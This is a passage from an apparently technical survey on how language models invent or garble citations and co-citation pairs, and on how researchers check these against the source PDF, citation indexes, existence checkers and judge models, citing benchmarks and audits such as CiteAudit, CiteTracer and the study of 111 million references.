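
Naser provides the largest test of agreement, though it tests whether works exist, not whether a document cites them. Ten small and mid-sized models answered questions on 101 topics in four fields, three times each, and produced 69,557 citations. Naser searched for each in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.

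Depending on the model, between 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) and 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of citations failed a strict matching rule. Under a looser rule, 9.3% to 23.8% failed, which is probably closer to the share of cited works that don't exist. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 citations that met only the looser rule, and it classified 71 as real. Most citations that failed the strict rule therefore probably referred to real works but had mistakes in the details.

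Agreement separated real works from the rest remarkably well. The table uses the strict rule.

| Title named by | Share matched to a real work |
|---|---|
| One model | 16.5% |
| Two models | 87.4% |
| Three models | 91.8% |
| Four models | 92.1% |
| Five or more models | 97% |
| One model, in one of three runs | 28.6% |
| One model, in two or three runs | 88.9% |

Of the titles named by three or more models, 95.6% were real. Naser argues that real titles recur because the models learned them from the same literature, while invented titles vary from run to run.

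The filters may be less effective than these figures suggest. A garbled title fails the strict rule and is unlikely to appear twice, so the filters partly detect misremembered details. The data also seem to include answers to another prompt, which asked the models to choose five papers from a supplied list. Naser reports failure rates of 74.1% when the prompt asked for recent works and 55.0% when it asked for foundational ones. Both exceed the overall rate of 41.7%, which would be expected if many other citations came from the supplied lists. Some models would then have agreed because they were given the same list.

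Models from the same family also agree with each other more than unrelated models do. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54% of the titles that at least one of them named, while most pairs of models shared 15% to 25%. Agreement between two related models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated ones.

### Why a false pair can win a vote

The works by Price and Merton are both real and widely cited, so a model may report them as co-cited in every run. The models in Naser's test also favored famous works. The median confirmed work had from 359 to more than 1,100 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical work in the same fields. Different models are most likely to name the same work when it is famous, and a model is also most likely to add a famous work from memory to an article that doesn't cite it.

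In an invented example, an article contains 80 true pairs, and a model reports all of them in every run. It also reports an average of 20 false pairs per run, drawn from 100 plausible ones. A researcher runs the model five times and keeps the pairs that appear in at least three runs.

If the errors are independent, each of the 100 false pairs has a probability of 0.2 of appearing in a run. The probability that it survives the vote is

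10·0.2³·0.8² + 5·0.2⁴·0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

About six false pairs therefore remain. But if the model reports the same 20 false pairs in every run, the vote removes none of them. In the middle row of the table, 10 false pairs appear in every run, and the other 90 each appear with probability 1/9.

| Errors | False pairs per run | False pairs after the vote | Precision after the vote | False pairs in all five runs |
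|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | 5.8 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Half shared | 20 | 11.0 | 0.88 | 10 |
| All shared | 20 | 20 | 0.80 | 20 |

A single run has a precision of 0.80 in all three cases, so the researcher can't use it to tell which case applies. More runs help only with errors that are independent between runs. If the researcher did eleven runs and kept the pairs that appeared in at least six, about one false pair would remain in the first case and all 20 in the last.

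Voting can also remove true pairs. If a model finds a pair in a long footnote 40% of the time, that pair has a 32% chance of appearing in at least three of five runs.

Comparing different models instead of repeated runs of one model helps if the models make different errors. But models trained on much of the same literature may associate the same works, and models given the same badly converted text may all misread the same column. GPT-5's repeated false pairs show that errors can recur within one model, but not whether a second model would make them too.

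### Choosing which pairs to check first

All these signals can help a researcher decide which pairs to check first. In the calibrated example above, 25 of the 100 pairs are false, and 20 of those are among the 50 with a probability of 0.6. A researcher who checks only those 50 finds 20 false pairs, compared with 12 or 13 from checking 50 at random, but misses the five with a probability of 0.9.

A pair is worth checking early if runs disagree about it, or if the model hedges or states a low probability. Confident wording is not a reason to skip a pair. Kumar's two readings suggest another comparison. The researcher can ask which works the article cites with Price, then separately ask for a list of the works in each footnote. A pair that appears only in the first answer is also worth checking early.

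Pairs that every run reports also need checking, especially when both works are famous. If there are too many to check individually, the researcher can check a random sample against the PDF. A sample of 30 would contain no false pairs about 4% of the time if 10% of these pairs were false, and about 40% of the time if 3% were false. Finding no false pairs in the sample can therefore rule out frequent errors but not occasional ones.

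## How can a reported relation be checked against the document?

A model's confidence can help in choosing which pairs to check first, but only the citing document shows whether a pair is real. A program can do much of the checking.

### A check in four steps

For each passage-level pair, the model should supply a quotation, its page, and the unit it claims (sentence, paragraph or footnote). Several tools call such a quotation a "citation", but here it is a quotation, to keep it apart from the citations in the article. The checker then does the following:

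1. Match both works to entries in the document's reference list.
2. Find an in-text marker for each work.
3. Confirm that the quotation contains both markers and stays within the claimed unit.
4. Find the quotation in the document, at the stated place and in one piece.

A document-level co-citation needs only the first step. The following invented article shows all four:

- Page 2: "Librarians first counted papers by hand [1], and a later hand-" (line break) "book set out the method [2]. Few of them repeated the count."
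- Page 5: "Indexes on magnetic tape reduced the work to hours [3]."
- References: [1] Adler 1961, [2] Brandt 1964, [3] Costa 1972.

Suppose a model reports that one sentence cites Adler with Brandt and another cites Adler with Costa.

| | Adler and Brandt | Adler and Costa |
|---|---|---|
| Model's quotation | "Librarians first counted papers by hand [1], and a later handbook set out the method [2]." (page 2) | "Indexes on magnetic tape reduced the work to hours [1, 3]." (page 5) |
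| 1. Both works in the list? | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Markers for both? | Yes, both on page 2 | Yes, on pages 2 and 5 |
| 3. Both markers in the quotation? | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Quotation in the text? | Yes, after rejoining "handbook" | No, page 5 has only [3] |

The false pair passes the first three steps, because both works are real references and the model added the missing marker to its quotation. It fails the fourth, which shows that the quotation is wrong but not that the pair is false, since another sentence might cite both works. In this article, the only marker for Adler is in a sentence that doesn't cite Costa, so the pair is false.

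Matching works to references must allow for some differences in form. *From Judgments to Issues* describes a comparable filter for legal citations that a model extracted from Italian tax judgments. For most types of citation, the program first searches the judgment for the citation's text, ignoring capitalization, spaces and punctuation. If that fails, it compares standard identifiers. If that also fails, it looks for the cited document's number within 100 characters of its year. It deletes any citation that fails all three tests.

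For scholarly papers, the last test would look for a surname near a year, which is risky in a bibliography. If "Adler, R. (1964)" stands just above "Brandt, K. (1961)", a search for Adler near 1961 succeeds even if the list contains no 1961 work by Adler. The legal filter also accepts a citation found anywhere in the judgment, so it corresponds to a document-level check.

### Finding a quotation in the text

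A strict character-by-character search would reject many correct quotations, because converting a PDF to text changes some characters and spaces. *ResearchQA*, a benchmark of 6,211 questions about 494 papers, uses a more tolerant search. Its program first edits both the quotation and the paper's text to remove differences caused by line-end hyphens, curly quotation marks and ligatures (single characters that stand for two letters, such as "ﬁ"). If the quotation still doesn't match, the program removes all spaces from both and tries again. The extracted text "set out the meth od" then matches the quotation "set out the method", because both become "setoutthemethod".

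For co-citations, the clean-up must keep the punctuation in citation markers. The first test in the legal filter would turn both "[1, 3]" and "[13]" into "13". Removing only the spaces keeps them distinct, as "[1,3]" and "[13]".

Another option is to compare embeddings and accept a quotation if its meaning is close enough to something in the paper. ResearchQA's developers rejected this method because it would accept an invented quotation on the paper's topic. The method suits co-citations even less. The false quotation about Adler and Costa differs from the real sentence by a single citation marker, which barely changes the meaning but is the only evidence of the co-citation.

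The table shows six of the eight models that answered the same 100 questions. The second column gives the share of each model's quotations that the program found in the paper. The third gives the share that matched a passage listed in advance as supporting the answer. The fourth covers questions with a false premise, where a model passed if it refused to answer or if all its quotations were real. The last column gives a Gemini model's grade for factual accuracy, from 1 to 5.

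| Model | Found in the paper | Matched a listed passage | Passed on false premises | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 72% | 74% | 4.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 49% | 65% | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 65% | 78% | 4.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 72% | 87% | 5.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 57% | 74% | 4.98 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70% | 66% | 48% | 4.75 |

The program couldn't find 15% to 30% of the quotations, even though the answers received nearly perfect grades for factual accuracy. An accurate answer is therefore weak evidence that the quotation given with it is real.

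Some of the quotations the program could not find were not invented. The program rejects paraphrases. It also searched extracted text, while models that can read PDFs received the PDF itself, so such a model could correctly quote a line that the extraction had garbled. The scores for false premises are all multiples of 1/23, so they seem to come from only 23 questions. If so, one question changes a score by more than four percentage points.

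### What a matched quotation does not prove

A real quotation can still be irrelevant. Gemini 3 Flash's quotations were usually real, but only about half matched a listed passage. This probably understates their relevance, because nobody can list every good passage in advance. An earlier version of the false-premise test accepted only listed passages, and accepting any real quotation instead raised scores by roughly 65 percentage points with no change in the models.

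A quotation's relevance is easier to judge for co-citations, because a program can look for the two citation markers. The program needs a rule to exclude quotations from the bibliography, which may contain two neighboring references but don't show that any passage cites them together. It also needs a rule to ignore an author's name in the text, as in "Price's law", unless the name points to a reference.

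A model can also create a false quotation by joining parts of separate sentences. If one sentence cites Price and another cites Merton, a quotation made from half of each will contain both citation markers. *TASCopilot* (2026), which describes an assistant for neutron-scattering research, reports such quotations among the errors of a model that extracted facts from 33 papers. Its program now stores quotations joined by an ellipsis as separate passages. For the same reason, the fourth step requires an unbroken quotation.

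A model can report a correct fact but support it with a faulty quotation. Two physicists in that project reviewed 268 facts that the model had marked as supported. They found that 186 were correct and had a sound quotation, 27 were correct but had a faulty quotation, and 55 had a wrong, vague or unsupported value. They looked first at facts that a program had flagged, so these shares don't describe the model's output as a whole.

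Even a relevant, unbroken quotation can mislead if its citation marker is matched to the wrong work. "(Adler 1961)" may refer to either of two works by Adler from that year, and in books that restart their numbering in each chapter, the same number can refer to different works. GROBID makes errors when linking markers to references, so this step needs a separate check.

The extracted reference list may also be incomplete. If the extractor lost the list's last page, the first step will reject true pairs. A checker can detect many such losses by looking for citation markers with no matching reference. For example, if the text contains the marker [48] but the extracted list stops at 45, references may be missing.

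### Correct answers with the wrong source

A model may also report a true relation but point to the wrong place in the document. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs, which averaged 41 pages. The models had to answer each question and draw a box around the paragraph, table or figure that supported the answer. The researchers had identified the necessary evidence by hiding one element at a time and checking whether a strong model could still answer without it.

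An answer counted as fully correct only if it scored at least 4 out of 5 and its source also passed. A source passed if a judge model rated its relevance at least 4 out of 5, or if the boxes covered at least 60% of the crucial elements. The table shows five of the 20 models.

| Model | Average answer score (out of 100) | Questions with a correct answer and source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0% |
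| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.5 | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |

The first column is an average grade and the second is a share of questions, so the gap between them is not exactly the share of correct answers with a wrong source. Little of the gap comes from badly placed boxes, which explained only 1% to 5% of each model's failures. A wrong page or element explained 35% to 52%, and most of the remaining failures were wrong answers.

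Ma and colleagues also found that halving the number of pixels in the page images reduced Qwen3-VL-235B's share of fully correct responses from 22.5% to 11.8%, but its answer score only from 72.3 to 66.8. Many open models received smaller page images than the leading commercial models, which may partly explain why the open models did worse.

Models may score higher on scholarly articles than these averages. According to The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers*, a news report on the benchmark, the highest score was 85.0 for academic and technical documents and 63.3 for newspapers and magazines. None of the questions was about co-citations, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, the results are a reason to search the rest of an article before rejecting a pair whose quotation is wrong.

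### Tools that record source positions

Some tools prevent invented quotations by having the model point to a passage and ordinary code copy the text from the source. The programmer Simon Willison describes this approach, which its inventor, Matt Yeung, named "deterministic quoting".

Anthropic's *Citations* describes such a feature for the company's Claude models. Software divides the document into sentences, the model indicates which ones support a statement, and the software returns their text. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic guaranteed that the results "contain valid pointers to the provided documents". In the invented article, Claude could still report that page 5 cites Adler with Costa, but the text returned for that page would contain only [3], so the pair would fail at the third step.

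A valid pointer doesn't guarantee that the passage supports the statement, or that the model found every relevant passage. For PDFs, the feature gives only page numbers, and it can't quote scans without extractable text. A researcher who needs pointers to individual footnotes can split the document into blocks, one per footnote, and the feature will then return the block number.

The feature also works poorly with a schema. According to the earlier version of the page, a request that combines the feature with strict JSON output will fail. The current version recommends asking for one line per field and warns that a prompt demanding only JSON may produce few or no quotations. Anthropic also tells users to check that every field has a value and a quotation, because the system guarantees neither.

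Goel and Kiraly (2025) presented LangExtract, a free software library, for Google in *Introducing LangExtract*. After the model writes the extracted text, the library searches the document for it and records its position. According to PyPI's *LangExtract* page, text the library can't find stays in the output without a position, so users have to filter it out themselves.

An extraction can receive a position even if its text isn't verbatim. HexDocs' *Alignment and Spans*, the guide to an Elixir version of the tool, describes matching rules that follow the original's. By default, they accept an extraction even if only its opening words appear in the document, and label it a partial match. The false quotation about Adler and Costa would receive a position because its first nine words are real. With partial matches switched off, it would probably still pass as an approximate match, which requires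 only 75% of its words to agree. A checker should accept only exact matches for markers.

LangExtract can also attach attributes to a piece of text, and these may come from what the model learned in training. Suppose the extracted text is "Price 1970" and its attribute is "co-cited with Merton". The library locates the words "Price 1970" but doesn't check the attribute, which contains the claim of co-citation. The Elixir guide calls attributes "untrusted". If the extracted text were the whole passage, the search would at least cover both citation markers.

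### A second model as judge

Code can find a string in the document, but it can't reliably determine whether two differently written references are to the same work, or what "the handbook mentioned above" refers to. A second language model can judge such cases, but it also makes errors.

In the neutron-scattering project, the model that extracted the facts also judged, in a separate pass, whether each stored passage supported its value. It flagged 32 of 69 wrong values (46%), but also 30 of 224 correct facts (13%). If the same rates held for 100 co-cited pairs of which 25 were false, the judge would flag about 12 false pairs and 10 true ones. Dropping the flagged pairs would raise precision only from 75% to about 83%. *TASCopilot* therefore treats the judge as a way to sort facts for human review.

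A judge from another developer may apply a different standard. *From Prompt to Variable* (2026), a study of data extracted from companies' financial reports, tested two judges on 60 records that the first had already accepted twice. The first judge accepted 57 of them again, and the second, GPT-6.2 Sol, accepted 42. The first judge's consistency doesn't show which of the two was right.

Adding more judges doesn't solve this problem. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a majority vote among judges with different standards is still not checked against the truth. It proposes testing the judges on cases with known answers.

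Judges also need access to the source text. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), the F1 scores of three judges rose from about 0.2 without the source text to between 0.34 and 0.48 with it. ResearchQA's developers dropped a score for whether the paper supported the answers, because a judge without access to the paper gave every system full marks.

Some results are more favorable. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), GPT-4o-mini classified faulty citations in answers from AI search tools. Its agreement with the majority of three human annotators ranged from 0.79 to 0.88 in Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports a lower kappa of 0.67 for a judge of bibliographic details, which agreed with a human on 419 of 521 fields. In some of the disagreements, the human recognized a preprint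 and its published version as the same work, but the judge did not. A checker that matches co-cited works would need a rule for linking preprints to their published versions.

Some apparent mistakes by judges are due to gaps in the answer key. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people reviewed 25 apparent false alarms. In 22 of them, the judge had found a real error that the key didn't cover. Two others were mistakes in the key, and one was unclear.

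None of these error rates measures how well a model judges co-citations. It is safer to have the model find the evidence and a person decide whether it supports the relation. In *A General Pipeline for Digesting Scientific Literature* (2026), a model located the sentence, table entry or caption behind each extracted value, and the author checked whether it supported the value. The author confirmed 108 of 110 miscellaneous items this way, although the test covered only ten records. To check a co-citation, a person would only have to read one short passage and look up two references.

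### Ruling a pair out

To rule out a pair, a reader has to check every passage that cites one of the two works, and choosing the work with fewer citation markers saves time. Simons counts five citations of Price in the 1975 article, one in footnote 6 and four elsewhere. If that count is complete, a reader could determine whether the article co-cites Price and Merton by checking those five places.

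A simple text search can miss citations. Searching for "[2]" misses ranges such as "[1–3]" unless the program expands them first, and searching for a name misses pointers such as "ibid." If note 12 cites Adler and note 13 reads "Ibid., p. 40; see also Costa 1972", a search for "Adler" finds only note 12, and the checker wrongly rules out the pair of Adler and Costa. To rule pairs out reliably, the checker must go through the notes in order and replace each pointer with the work it stands for. Even then, "Ibid., p. 7" in note 14 would be ambiguous, because note 13 cites two works.

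Tools that match extracted text to its position in the document can also misplace repeated pointers such as "Ibid." The Elixir version of LangExtract assigns repeated extractions to successive occurrences in the text. If a model extracts "Ibid." from note 14 but skips the one in note 13, the tool may place it in note 13. Including the note number in the extracted text avoids this error.

The result also depends on whether the checker looks for co-citation within a sentence or within a footnote. If a sentence has note 12, which cites Adler but not Costa, after its first clause and a note that cites only Costa after its second, the sentence co-cites Adler and Costa but neither footnote does. A checker who rules out a pair should therefore state which unit they used.

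When a search finds nothing, that result applies only to the text searched. In the neutron-scattering project, the model marked 19 of the reviewed facts as "not found", and the reviewers agreed with 18. But the model had received only extracts, typically about 15,000 characters per paper, so the facts could have been elsewhere in the papers. Likewise, a checker who finds no shared passage should record the pair as undetermined if a footnote is missing from the converted text or an "ibid." is unresolved.

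## Can citation indexes confirm or refute a relation?

A researcher can also check a reported pair in a citation index, without opening the PDF. An existence look-up checks whether each work was published. A reference-list look-up checks whether both works are among the references the index holds for the citing document.

The table shows the results of both look-ups for an invented article that cites Adler and Brandt in one sentence and Costa in another. Dahl's work is real, but the article doesn't cite it. Evans's work was never published.

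| Reported pair | Do both works exist? | Are both in the article's reference list? | Does one sentence cite both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler and Brandt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adler and Costa | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brandt and Dahl | Yes | No | No |
| Adler and Evans | No | No | No |

Checking whether each work exists refutes only the pair with Evans. Checking the document's reference list in an index also refutes the pair with Dahl, but it can't show that Adler and Costa are cited in different sentences, because indexes usually don't record where in the text a document cites each work. If the list is complete and correct, an index can therefore settle whether a document cites both works. It can also refute a passage-level pair when either work is missing from the list, but it usually can't confirm that the same passage cites both.

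Simons's paper does not establish whether Chubin and Moitra's 1975 article, which GPT-5 misread, cites Merton or Cole and Cole at all. Such a list would show that, but not whether the article cites them in the same footnote as Price.

### How existence checkers work

Most automated checkers check only whether each cited work exists, because their developers want to catch references that authors copied from a chatbot. A checker splits each reference into fields, searches for the work, and compares the fields with the records it finds.

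CiteTracer, the checker that Li and colleagues built, searches in four stages, starting with the one that takes the least work and ending with the broadest. It looks in a store of references it has already verified, follows any link or DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication), queries eight scholarly databases, and finally searches the web. It stops once it has enough evidence that the reference is real. Ordinary code compares the fields after removing differences in capitalization, punctuation and known abbreviations, and language models judge the remaining cases. The verdict is "real", "hallucinated" or "potential". "Potential" covers cases that the available records can't settle, such as "Kate" for "Katherine", a blog post, or a volume number that no database lists.

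*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence with only two verdicts, real and fake. Its checker requires a strict match for titles but allows variations in authors' names. To save time, it immediately accepts a reference if the similarity between its embedding and that of a stored record is above 0.92. This shortcut could let through a reference that differs from a real one by a single word.

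The simplest of the three checkers compares titles alone. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) accepts a reference if its title has an edit-distance-based similarity of at least 0.9 to a title found in the search. The same difference in wording lowers this similarity less when the titles are longer. "Counting papers by hand" and "Counting readers by hand" have a similarity of 0.875, so the checker would treat them as different works. If both titles continue with "in the research library", the similarity rises to 0.94 and the checker would accept one for the other.

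A citation labeled "fake" or "hallucinated" may refer to a real work. CiteTracer applies "hallucinated" to a real work cited with the wrong year, and CiteAudit's "fake" also includes real works cited with incorrect details. Someone extracting co-citations needs to know which kind of error the checker found, because a work cited with the wrong year can often still be identified.

Shi and colleagues tested their checker and several others on two sets of references. They built the first from clean database records, adding errors to some of them. The second came from manuscripts and other scholarly records, with any existing errors left in.

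| Checker | Constructed set: real references flagged | Constructed set: faulty references caught | Manuscript set: real references flagged | Manuscript set: faulty references caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 4% | 97% | 5% | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14% | 75% | 14% | 75% |
| GPTZero | 17% | 72% | 47% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 91% | 48% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 99% | 26% | 75% |

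GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the constructed set but almost half of the 2,889 in the manuscript set, while Claude's false alarms fell. A checker's false-alarm rate on one collection therefore seems to be a poor guide to its rate on another. Shi and colleagues argue that their constructed errors resemble natural ones because GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 72% of the faulty references in both sets. That comparison leaves out the real references, on which GPTZero's false-alarm rate rose from 17% to 47%.

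CiteTracer gave the right verdict for 97.6% of 2,450 references in a benchmark constructed by its developers, with the references supplied in BibTeX, a structured text format. Of 957 references that conference chairs had identified as fabricated, it labeled 929 "hallucinated" and the other 28 "potential". This second set contained no real references, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

### Extraction errors that look like fabrication

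False alarms matter more when non-existent references are rare. Xu and colleagues ran their checker on 2.2 million references from 56,381 conference papers, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen assistants checked the flagged references by hand over about a month and found that 1,301 were valid and 490 pointed to websites or other non-academic sources. Only 739 (29%) were invalid, of which 136 were real works cited with wrong details and 603 were works that nobody could trace.

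A review of 400 accepted references found no errors that the checker had missed. But a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of about 0.7%, or more than 15,000 invalid references in the whole collection.

Two other studies had to discard most of what their programs flagged. *HalluCitation Matters* checked 17,842 computational linguistics papers with a program, which couldn't match at least one reference in 2,950 of them. Manual checks confirmed a non-existent or seriously wrong reference in only 295. They confirmed one in 5% of papers with a single flagged reference and in 77% of papers with four or more. Isolated flags often came from OCR or parsing errors.

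Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, accepted only exact matches. This left 5 to 10 references per paper to check by hand, or roughly 1,800 to 3,500 for 353 papers. After checking, they counted 38 "mysterious" citations in 13 papers. Some had reworded titles, and others referred to no real work. All were in the 2025 proceedings of the four conferences studied, whose 2021 proceedings had none. Many of the false alarms involved earlier versions of preprints, whose titles can change, or papers from a publisher that the databases covered inconsistently.

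Reading references from a PDF can add further false alarms. CiteTracer wrongly labeled 34 of 1,023 real references (3.3%) as hallucinated when it received them in BibTeX, but 69 of 1,015 (6.8%) when it extracted them from PDFs. For another checker, Hallucinator, the rate rose from 3% to 17%. GPT-5.5 showed no such increase.

In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 surveys about language models led to no identifiable work. He later withdrew that result. For the corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), he read the references from the LaTeX files used to produce the surveys' PDFs. He found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 he could check, or 0.14%.

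The original program classified 939 references as "phantoms". İlter traced 731 of them to references in the source files, and 652 of those matched the cited work automatically. None turned out to be fabricated. The other 208 matched no reference and were probably pieces of tables, captions or broken lines.

The program raised hundreds of false alarms and missed all 13 fabricated references. Many of the DOIs that appeared to be invented were real but had lost the space after them. If the text reads "10.1000/abc URL" and the extractor removes the space, the program looks up "10.1000/abcURL", which doesn't exist. Nine of the 13 fabricated references were in the 16 papers, out of 50, from which the program extracted nothing.

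The corrected figure also has limits, because İlter prepared his verdicts with an AI assistant, nobody else checked them, and most of the 326 verdicts didn't involve a separate search. Even so, the rate shows why flags need checking. If 14 of 10,000 references are fabricated and a checker performs as CiteAudit did on manuscripts, it would catch about 13 of them and flag about 515 real ones, so only about one flag in 40 would be correct.

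### An audit of 111 million references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many references don't exist without deciding which ones, because nobody can check millions of flagged references by hand. They searched two citation indexes for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and matched 95.1%. They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove items that were probably not academic references, which left 2.33% unmatched, and better title extraction reduced this to 1.54%. They looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

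Some real references still had no match, but their share stayed fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treated this share as the normal error rate of their method and attributed the later increase to language models. If 1% of references were unmatched before 2023 and 1.4% in a later month, then out of a million references from that month, 14,000 would be unmatched and about 4,000 of those would count as non-existent. The method can't identify which 4,000, so it can't settle whether a particular reference is real.

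The excess grew fastest from mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 non-existent references in 2025, assuming the trends up to August continued. The collections differ in how the references were obtained.

| Collection | References | Source of the references | Estimated non-existent, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 44.1 million | LaTeX files for 61% of papers, GROBID for the rest | 0.39% |
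| bioRxiv (biology) | 21.2 million | XML records from the platform | 0.21% |
| SSRN (mainly social sciences) | 26.8 million | Crossref records | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central (biomedicine) | 19.2 million | Full text of a 10% sample of articles | 0.27% |

The rate rose in all four collections, so errors from one extraction method can't explain the increase. But the table doesn't show which method is most accurate, because the collections also differ in subject and authorship. İlter's two audits give a more direct comparison because they covered the same 50 papers.

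Subtracting a baseline works only if ordinary errors remain equally common. If authors began to cite more works that the indexes don't cover, the excess would include some of those works. Zhao and colleagues report that their estimates held up in several sensitivity tests. They also found a larger excess in fields where papers showed stronger signs of AI-assisted writing, which supports their explanation.

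### Non-existent references that the PDF contains

Peer review removes few of these references. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. Those versions still contained 85% of the references the team considered non-existent. Anyone who extracts references from recent articles should therefore expect some references to works that do not exist.

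Xu and colleagues could not trace a work cited in a 2025 conference paper, "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson. If a model leaves this reference out, its list no longer matches the document, and the untraceable reference becomes harder to notice.

Replacing the reference with a similar real work is worse, because it creates a false relation. One survey in İlter's audit cites a paper called "ContrastiveMix", on understanding spoken language, by Lin, Chen and Liu. There is a real paper on a method of that name, but it is by Do, Lee and Hwang and is about information retrieval. A program that substituted this paper for the reference would wrongly report that the survey cites it.

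İlter calls references that mix real and invented details "chimeric". Nine of the 13 fabricated references were chimeric, and an automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine. Two others included the correct arXiv identifier of the work they distorted, so a checker that relied on the identifier would have accepted them.

With other errors, the intended work is still clear. Sixteen papers cite a real article on a method called AugMix under the wrong title. Xu and colleagues traced this error to the citation button on a conference website. An analyst who counts co-citations should treat these citations as references to the real article.

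An extractor can handle both situations by keeping the reference exactly as printed and storing any link to an index record in a separate field. Another field can record whether the look-up verified the work, found it with different details, found nothing, or failed. İlter's audit separates "not found" from "not checked" in this way, so that a failed database query isn't taken as evidence that a work doesn't exist.

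### References in the index that are not in the PDF

Reference-list look-ups can also fail because the index may hold the wrong list. When publishers register an article with Crossref, they usually submit its references too, and Crossref passes these on without checking them against the article. In *Sneaked references*, Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2023) found lists containing references that did not appear in the articles. One article had seven references, but Crossref had 47 for it. Dimensions had 13, none of which were in the article. A reference-list look-up for that article in Dimensions would have rejected all the true pairs and confirmed only false ones.

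In a larger 2025 study, Besançon and colleagues examined 4,077 articles from the *International Journal of Innovative Science and Research Technology*. They found 80,205 sneaked references in the Crossref records of 2,782 articles, an average of 29 per record. All cited the same journal. One article received 6,059 undue citations, some of which also reached Dimensions and OpenAlex. The researchers could not determine whether someone had added the references deliberately or the registration process had malfunctioned.

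They compared three ways of finding sneaked references:

- Subtracting the number of references that GROBID extracted from the number in Crossref overestimated the total by 7%, because GROBID missed some real references.
- Finding GROBID's last reference in the Crossref list and counting everything after it gave the figure of 80,205. This worked because the sneaked references always came at the end, but GROBID's mistakes still required corrections specific to this journal.
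- Searching the PDF's text for each reference in Crossref gave 80,909. A reference counted as sneaked if the most similar passage scored below 60 out of 100.

The last two methods gave the same count for 2,953 of the 3,186 articles on which the researchers could compare them.

Searching the text is the most useful of these methods for checking a language model's output, because it doesn't depend on finding the bibliography. It would need a stricter threshold, though, because a model may report a reference that closely resembles one in the document, whereas sneaked references usually look nothing like the real ones.

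False co-citations from sneaked references can outnumber the real ones. An article with 20 real references has 190 document-level pairs, and 29 sneaked references would add 986 false pairs. The *International Journal of Laser Dentistry* apparently added false references by mistake. It registered 155 references for every article, filling up each list with the same unrelated works. An index would show many of its articles co-citing these works, so discarding pairs that occur in only one article would not remove these false pairs.

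It is unclear how common the problem is elsewhere. Besançon and colleagues also compared the lengths of reference lists for 47 million documents and found 4.2 million with noticeably more references in Crossref than GROBID had extracted. Some of these documents had references in supplementary files, which GROBID had not processed, and they couldn't reliably separate these cases from sneaked references.

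### Missing, merged and stub records

An index may also lack references that the document contains. Crossref had no references for 855 of the 4,077 articles in the 2025 study. In the 2023 study, which covered three journals from one publisher, Dimensions lacked at least 41% of the references in the articles. These journals had unusual problems, so the figures don't describe indexes in general. Still, a work's absence from an index's list doesn't prove that the document doesn't cite it. If the PDF has 50 references and the index lists 30, a pair missing from the index is neither confirmed nor refuted.

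Merged records cause errors that are harder to see. Besançon and colleagues noticed that some Crossref reference lists use the DOI of a whole book for several of its chapters. If an article cites two chapters by different authors, the index shows one work cited twice and omits the co-citation between the chapters.

Existence look-ups can also wrongly confirm a work that doesn't exist, because Google Scholar contains stub records, which are entries based only on other papers' references. Xu and colleagues found one for a supposed 2018 article on detecting tampered hardware. Several papers cite the article, but the journal never published it, and the volume and page numbers don't match the journal's records for that year. *HalluCitation Matters* describes a similar entry for a non-existent conference paper on attacking language models.

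Zhao and colleagues found that entries for non-existent works have multiplied since 2024. Their audit accepts a title if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it. It probably counts some non-existent works as real, because a reference to one is more likely to pass such a check the more often authors copy it.

Even a full text on the web doesn't prove that the cited publication exists. Bienz and colleagues traced one mysterious citation to an unfinished paper with empty figures on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can upload papers. Someone had uploaded it on the day of the submission deadline for the conference where the citing paper appeared. A title search would have found it, but it wasn't in the proceedings where it had supposedly been published.

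## Which changes in procedure reduce false relations?

A better procedure can prevent some false relations, whereas checks against the document or an index catch them only after a model has reported them. The most promising changes are to give the model shorter pieces of text, replace names with numbers, or have ordinary code do the pairing. These changes give the model fewer chances to add works that the paper doesn't cite. Nobody seems to have measured how many false co-citations they prevent, so the evidence comes from related tasks, such as parsing references or extracting data about materials.

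### Splitting the task

A long bibliography requires a long structured answer, which a model may cut off or garble. Splitting the work keeps each answer short and confines a failure to one piece. Zhu and colleagues tested this with Mistral-Small-3.2. For extraction, they sent the document one page at a time. For the end-to-end task, they had the model copy out the references and parse them in a second step. In a third version, they used embeddings to select the parts of the document likely to contain references and sent only those. The table shows the F1 scores.

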